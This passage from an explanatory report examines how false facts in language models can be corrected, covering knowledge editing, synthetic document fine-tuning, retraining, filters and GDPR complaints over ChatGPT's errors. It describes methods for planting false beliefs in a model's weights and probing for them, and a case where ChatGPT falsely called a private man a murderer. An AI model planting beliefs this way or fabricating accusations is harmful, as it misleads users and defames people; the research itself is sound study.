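Another option is to edit in the retraction, which gives the method a proper subject (the hospital's paper) and a new answer ("retracted"). But someone who asks about migraine won't usually mention the paper, so the model would have to connect the retraction with a claim it may have learned from an encyclopedia. Judging by Jung and colleagues' reasoning scores, it usually wouldn't make that connection.

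A developer could also use "uncertain" as the target. Every edit in the standard test sets has a definite new answer, so high scores on them don't show whether this would work. With either kind of target, correcting the claim would take several edits. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing what a model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says when asked for Seattle's famous landmark. The developer would have to edit what the model says about the extract and, separately, what it says about migraine treatments.

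### How deeply a model takes in a new fact

A developer can also write documents that treat the new fact as true and train the model on them, instead of calculating a change to the weights. This is called synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared it with AlphaEdit and with telling the model the fact in its instructions. They planted 24 claims, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from invented news about recent events to the obviously false "gravity follows an inverse cube law".

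For the prompting method, another AI model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the best one. For synthetic document fine-tuning, an AI model wrote about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents for each claim. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because without them the trained model brought up the claim in unrelated conversations.

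They then tested each claim in three ways. To measure generality, they set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model that had been taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might be asked to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To measure robustness, they told the model that part of its training had been false, asked it to find the error in a text, or had another AI model argue with it over four turns.

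In the third test, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones based on the model's internal activity. They then checked how it classified the planted claim.

| Method | Used in related tasks | Survived challenges | Looked true to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly | Often not | Mostly |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | Rarely | Much less often |
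| Synthetic documents | Mostly | Mostly, except some absurd claims | Mostly, except absurd claims |

The researchers tested AlphaEdit on a harder task than it was designed for, because they had to break several paragraphs of background for each claim into single-sentence edits. Real corrections also come with background, though, and AlphaEdit often got one piece of the background into the model without the rest.

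Even training on synthetic documents left detectable traces. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe to separate false statements from true ones, including planted ones. It caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. Whether a model treated a planted claim as true could also depend on the question. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

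Longer reasoning didn't correct the error. A reasoning model that had learned the 450°F claim answered 450°F even after mentioning that 350°F was common advice. If that holds more widely, a chatbot won't correct an error that is well embedded in its weights just by reasoning about it.

Variety seems to explain much of the method's success, since documents of many kinds worked better than paraphrases of the same text. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) likewise found that introducing a new fact through a story helped in every setting tested. Unfortunately, a published error gains the same variety as other works repeat it. By the time a journal retracts the migraine trial, those works may have stated the 40% figure in many different ways.

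The 24 claims in the main tests were all false, and they contradicted what the model had already learned, except for those about events after its original training. A true correction should be easier to teach the model, because the rest of its knowledge is more likely to be consistent with it. But Slocum and colleagues always tested one definite claim against another. An AI judge decided which claim each answer fitted better, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. After a retraction, the right answer might be "we don't know whether the extract works", which this scoring would have excluded.

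## Retraining models on corrected text

Developers replace their models regularly, so the simplest way to deal with an error in the weights is to wait for the next version. If the journal has retracted the migraine trial by the time the developer gathers new training text, the next model could learn about the retraction. Whether it does depends on how much of the text still repeats the 40% figure and on whether the developer trains the new model from scratch.

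### What an update can change

Adding newer documents takes the least effort. Text collected after the retraction may include the notice and perhaps an amended encyclopedia article, but it will also include most of the old pages, because nobody has taken them down. The notice itself may be missing, as it was for most of the retracted papers that researchers looked up in the peS2o collection.

The developer can also remove bad documents before training. Software can find a retracted paper by its DOI, but not the unmarked works that repeat its claim. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a similar difficulty at OpenAI, after someone asked for a copy of all their personal data in its training text. The company replied that it doesn't organise the text by person and has no index like a search engine's. It said it could look for an exact identifier,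 such as an email address, but that this wouldn't find everything about the person. It offered to filter the person's verified details out of future training runs. A claim about a plant extract is harder to find than an email address, because every writer may have worded it differently.

A third option is to train the model further on documents that state the correction, much as in synthetic document fine-tuning.

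Removing documents works best if the developer trains a new model from scratch, because that model is never trained on them. But starting over is expensive, and a developer can instead continue training an existing model. In that case, leaving the encyclopedia article out of the new text doesn't undo what the model already learned from it.

### When the error outnumbers its correction

If 300 pages give the 40% figure and three report the retraction, a model that matched those proportions would give the 40% figure 99% of the time.

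Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that the balance of true and false sentences in training text can matter a great deal. They further trained two small models on text that included, for each of 11 countries, 465 true sentences about its capital and either 500 or 1,000 false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models favoured the false capital in 54.5% of direct comparisons when there were 500 false sentences per country, and in all of them when there were 1,000.

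The true version has an advantage when the false ones differ from each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. A model that copied these proportions would give the correct solutions 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main test gave the correct solutions 59.0%. When a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, that model gave the correct solutions 48.8%, so it did not favour them. The smaller models did not favour the correct solutions in either case.

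The usual test overstates how well models favour the right answer, because it compares that answer with only one wrong answer. Suppose half the text gives the right answer and the other half is split equally among ten wrong ones. A model that copies these proportions gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so it passes every comparison without favouring the truth. Krestnikov's largest model scored 87.4% on a test of this kind.

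An error that spreads by copying resembles the single false rule, because every copy gives the same 40%. But consistency can't be the whole explanation, because in another of Krestnikov's experiments the correct solutions got 55.6% against a simpler rule that was just as consistent. The experiments also used tiny models doing maths, so the percentages may not carry over to chatbots and medicine.

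A model can also learn to favour text that looks reliable. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B on invented biographies in which different styles of text gave different facts about the same person. When the training data contained equal numbers of each style, the model favoured newspaper-style text over novel-style text 63.9% of the time and over social media posts 60.7% of the time. It also favoured correctly spelled text over poorly spelled text.

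The model seems to have learned these preferences from how often each kind of text agrees with the rest. Li and colleagues added neutral texts about some of the people, and nine in ten of these texts agreed with the novels. The model then favoured the novels over the newspapers for other people too. *Taken out of context* (2023) similarly found that a model trained on conflicting news sources learned to repeat the more reliable one.

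A developer could perhaps use this to teach a model to favour publishers' notices. Without that training, a formal style won't help the migraine correction much, because the review, the encyclopedia article and the news story are formal too. A preference of 60–65% when both sides have equal numbers also seems too weak to overcome a 100-to-one majority.

Models can favour a repeated claim over one from a more reliable source, even when the repetition adds no evidence. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting documents and a question. Most favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed one social media user's claim twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's. Naming two users above a single copy of the claim made much less difference, so the repeated text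 mattered more than the number of people behind it. The experiment tested supplied documents, not training data. Further training reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model, so developers may be able to fix part of the problem.

### Training on the truth after a falsehood

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair models that had already learned the false capitals. They checked whether a repaired model favoured the right capital in direct comparisons, and whether it could still use its knowledge in a card game.

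The game board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program gives the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The program then picks the city that best fits the answers. The questions overlap enough that one wrong answer doesn't change the pick. Picking at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. The training text included no examples of the game.

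The model kept giving false answers after further training that left out the false statements. After 2,048 more training steps on true statements about other countries, the number of answers that gave the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. False answers also persisted in smaller trials with other models.

In the main correction study, false statements had replaced the true ones in the earlier training text. Training on the true facts restored the direct answers, with the models favouring the right capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons. But the program picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It scored 88.4% with models that went through the same correction but had never learned the falsehoods.

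The score was low because the corrected models had become almost useless at the yes-or-no questions, answering "true" about half the time whatever the right answer was. The old falsehoods weren't directly responsible, since the program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The models did badly even when the true and false capitals were in the same group of four, where either capital would have led to the same answer. Before the correction, the program had still picked the right card 81–94% of the time with the same models. The damage therefore appeared during the correction, which makes it different from the continued influence effect in people.

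Any further training can damage a model, so the experiment needed controls. Each misled model had a twin trained on true statements in the same positions and amounts. The researchers trained copies of both twins on the true facts and other copies on neutral text, for equal numbers of steps. In the three runs, training on the true facts rather than neutral text lowered the misled models' scores by 67.3, 27.3 and 72.4 percentage points more than it lowered their twins' scores. The loss therefore depended on the earlier false training.

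The main limitation is that this result comes from one small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 11 capitals in each run. The researchers planned to test three models on three kinds of fact, for nine combinations in all. In six of them, models that had learned only true facts weren't good enough at the game to begin with. In two others, some of those models did poorly after further training, so the researchers couldn't attribute poor performance to the falsehoods. Nobody knows whether a leading chatbot would react the same way.

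In a second study, the earlier training text had included true statements about each capital beside the false ones, and most of the ability to play the game survived correction. Correction raised the direct score to 98.8%, while the game score fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. In a small pilot with one of these corrected models, stating the right capital in the question raised the score from 43 of 55 boards to all 55. Retrieval may therefore make up for an imperfect repair.

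The two studies differed in other ways, and several of the twins did poorly in the second, so we can't be sure that the true statements protected the models. If they did, models would have less protection against errors in new findings. There may be almost no text that contradicts the migraine trial until a journal retracts it.

Larger models can also answer a direct question correctly and then fail to use that answer. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models, including leading ones, on 300 false premises. Models that corrected a premise when asked about it directly went along with it when it was part of a task. A chatbot that correctly says the journal has retracted the migraine trial might still write a patient leaflet based on the 40% figure.

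### The number faded and the story stayed

False claims are often more complicated than giving the wrong capital city for a country. In January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them with lighting fires on purpose.

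Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, three times each. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, and others gave 13, 18 or 133, so searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false claims.

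In a separate set of questions about how many people police had charged, replies giving the false number, 183, fell from 22 of 48 to three as training went on. But most of the early replies of 183 turned into 133, which is still far above 24. The researchers checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, as someone might when deciding whether arson was a major problem. The replies gave the wrong result in 86 of 96 checks, up from 78. This is weaker evidence than the claims about arrests, because models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133 and were wrong 68 times.

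The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to see which part of the posts led the model to repeat the story. When the text had the right number but said police had arrested 24 people for arson, seven of 12 answers included a claim of arson arrests. When it had the wrong number but described the charges accurately, none did. In the migraine case, a model would probably still produce the claim that the extract works even if "40%" were deleted from every page.

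### Versions and copies that stay in use

Even if retraining fully corrects an error, only people who use the new version of the model benefit. Companies often build products around a particular version and test them carefully, which gives them a reason not to switch. As long as the developer keeps the old version available, the developer's own chatbot can give the corrected answer while another company's app still gives the old one.

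Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't change or withdraw their copies. It can publish a better version, but people have to choose to install it. Old weights can stay in use for years. For example, Tian and Rizoiu's 2026 experiments included Llama 3.1 8B, which came out in 2024. People also train downloaded models further and publish the results, which start out with whatever errors the original had learned, and correcting the original doesn't correct the models already trained from it.

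A developer can quickly add a filter, which blocks certain questions or answers without changing the weights. This may be the best option if a false statement could soon hurt someone. But a filter that blocks answers containing both the extract's name and "40%" would miss "two fifths". It would also block an answer explaining that the journal had retracted the 40% result. And anyone running the model from downloaded weights can leave the filter out.

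### What OpenAI said it could correct

Two complaints by the Austrian privacy group noyb concern errors about named people. They rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

The first complaint, from April 2024, was about a wrong date of birth. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and the company told him this was impossible. OpenAI said it could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

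The second complaint concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. When he complained, OpenAI sent a standard reply, according to noyb (2025). Noyb asked Norway's regulator to order the company to delete the answer and "fine-tune" the model to give accurate results about him.

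The Decoder couldn't reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noyb had released only a screenshot of the answer. Without the full conversation, outsiders can't rule out that Holmen's earlier questions influenced the answer.

By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had released a model that could search the web, and ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer. The group said the false information was still in the system (Dawn, 2025). It can't inspect the model's weights to check, but its suspicion is reasonable because adding search doesn't change them.

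The training data may also contain no false document to remove. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, points out that a hallucination is new content, not a copy of an error in the training data. If no page ever accused Holmen of murder, cleaning the training text wouldn't necessarily stop a model from making the accusation. Fine-tuning might, but Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that a regulator should test the repaired model with other questions as well as the original one.

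Neither complaint has led to a decision, so no regulator has yet ruled in these cases on whether OpenAI must correct the model itself or may simply stop it from showing the false statement. Austria's regulator tried to settle the first complaint, then concluded in September 2024 that the case wasn't Austria's alone to handle. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the group's AI cases, still showed it as pending two years and five months after it began. The Holmen complaint is now with the Irish regulator too. It was still pending after a year and eight months, and the last entry in noyb's log is from June 2025. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that the move to Ireland may have stalled other European cases about ChatGPT as well.
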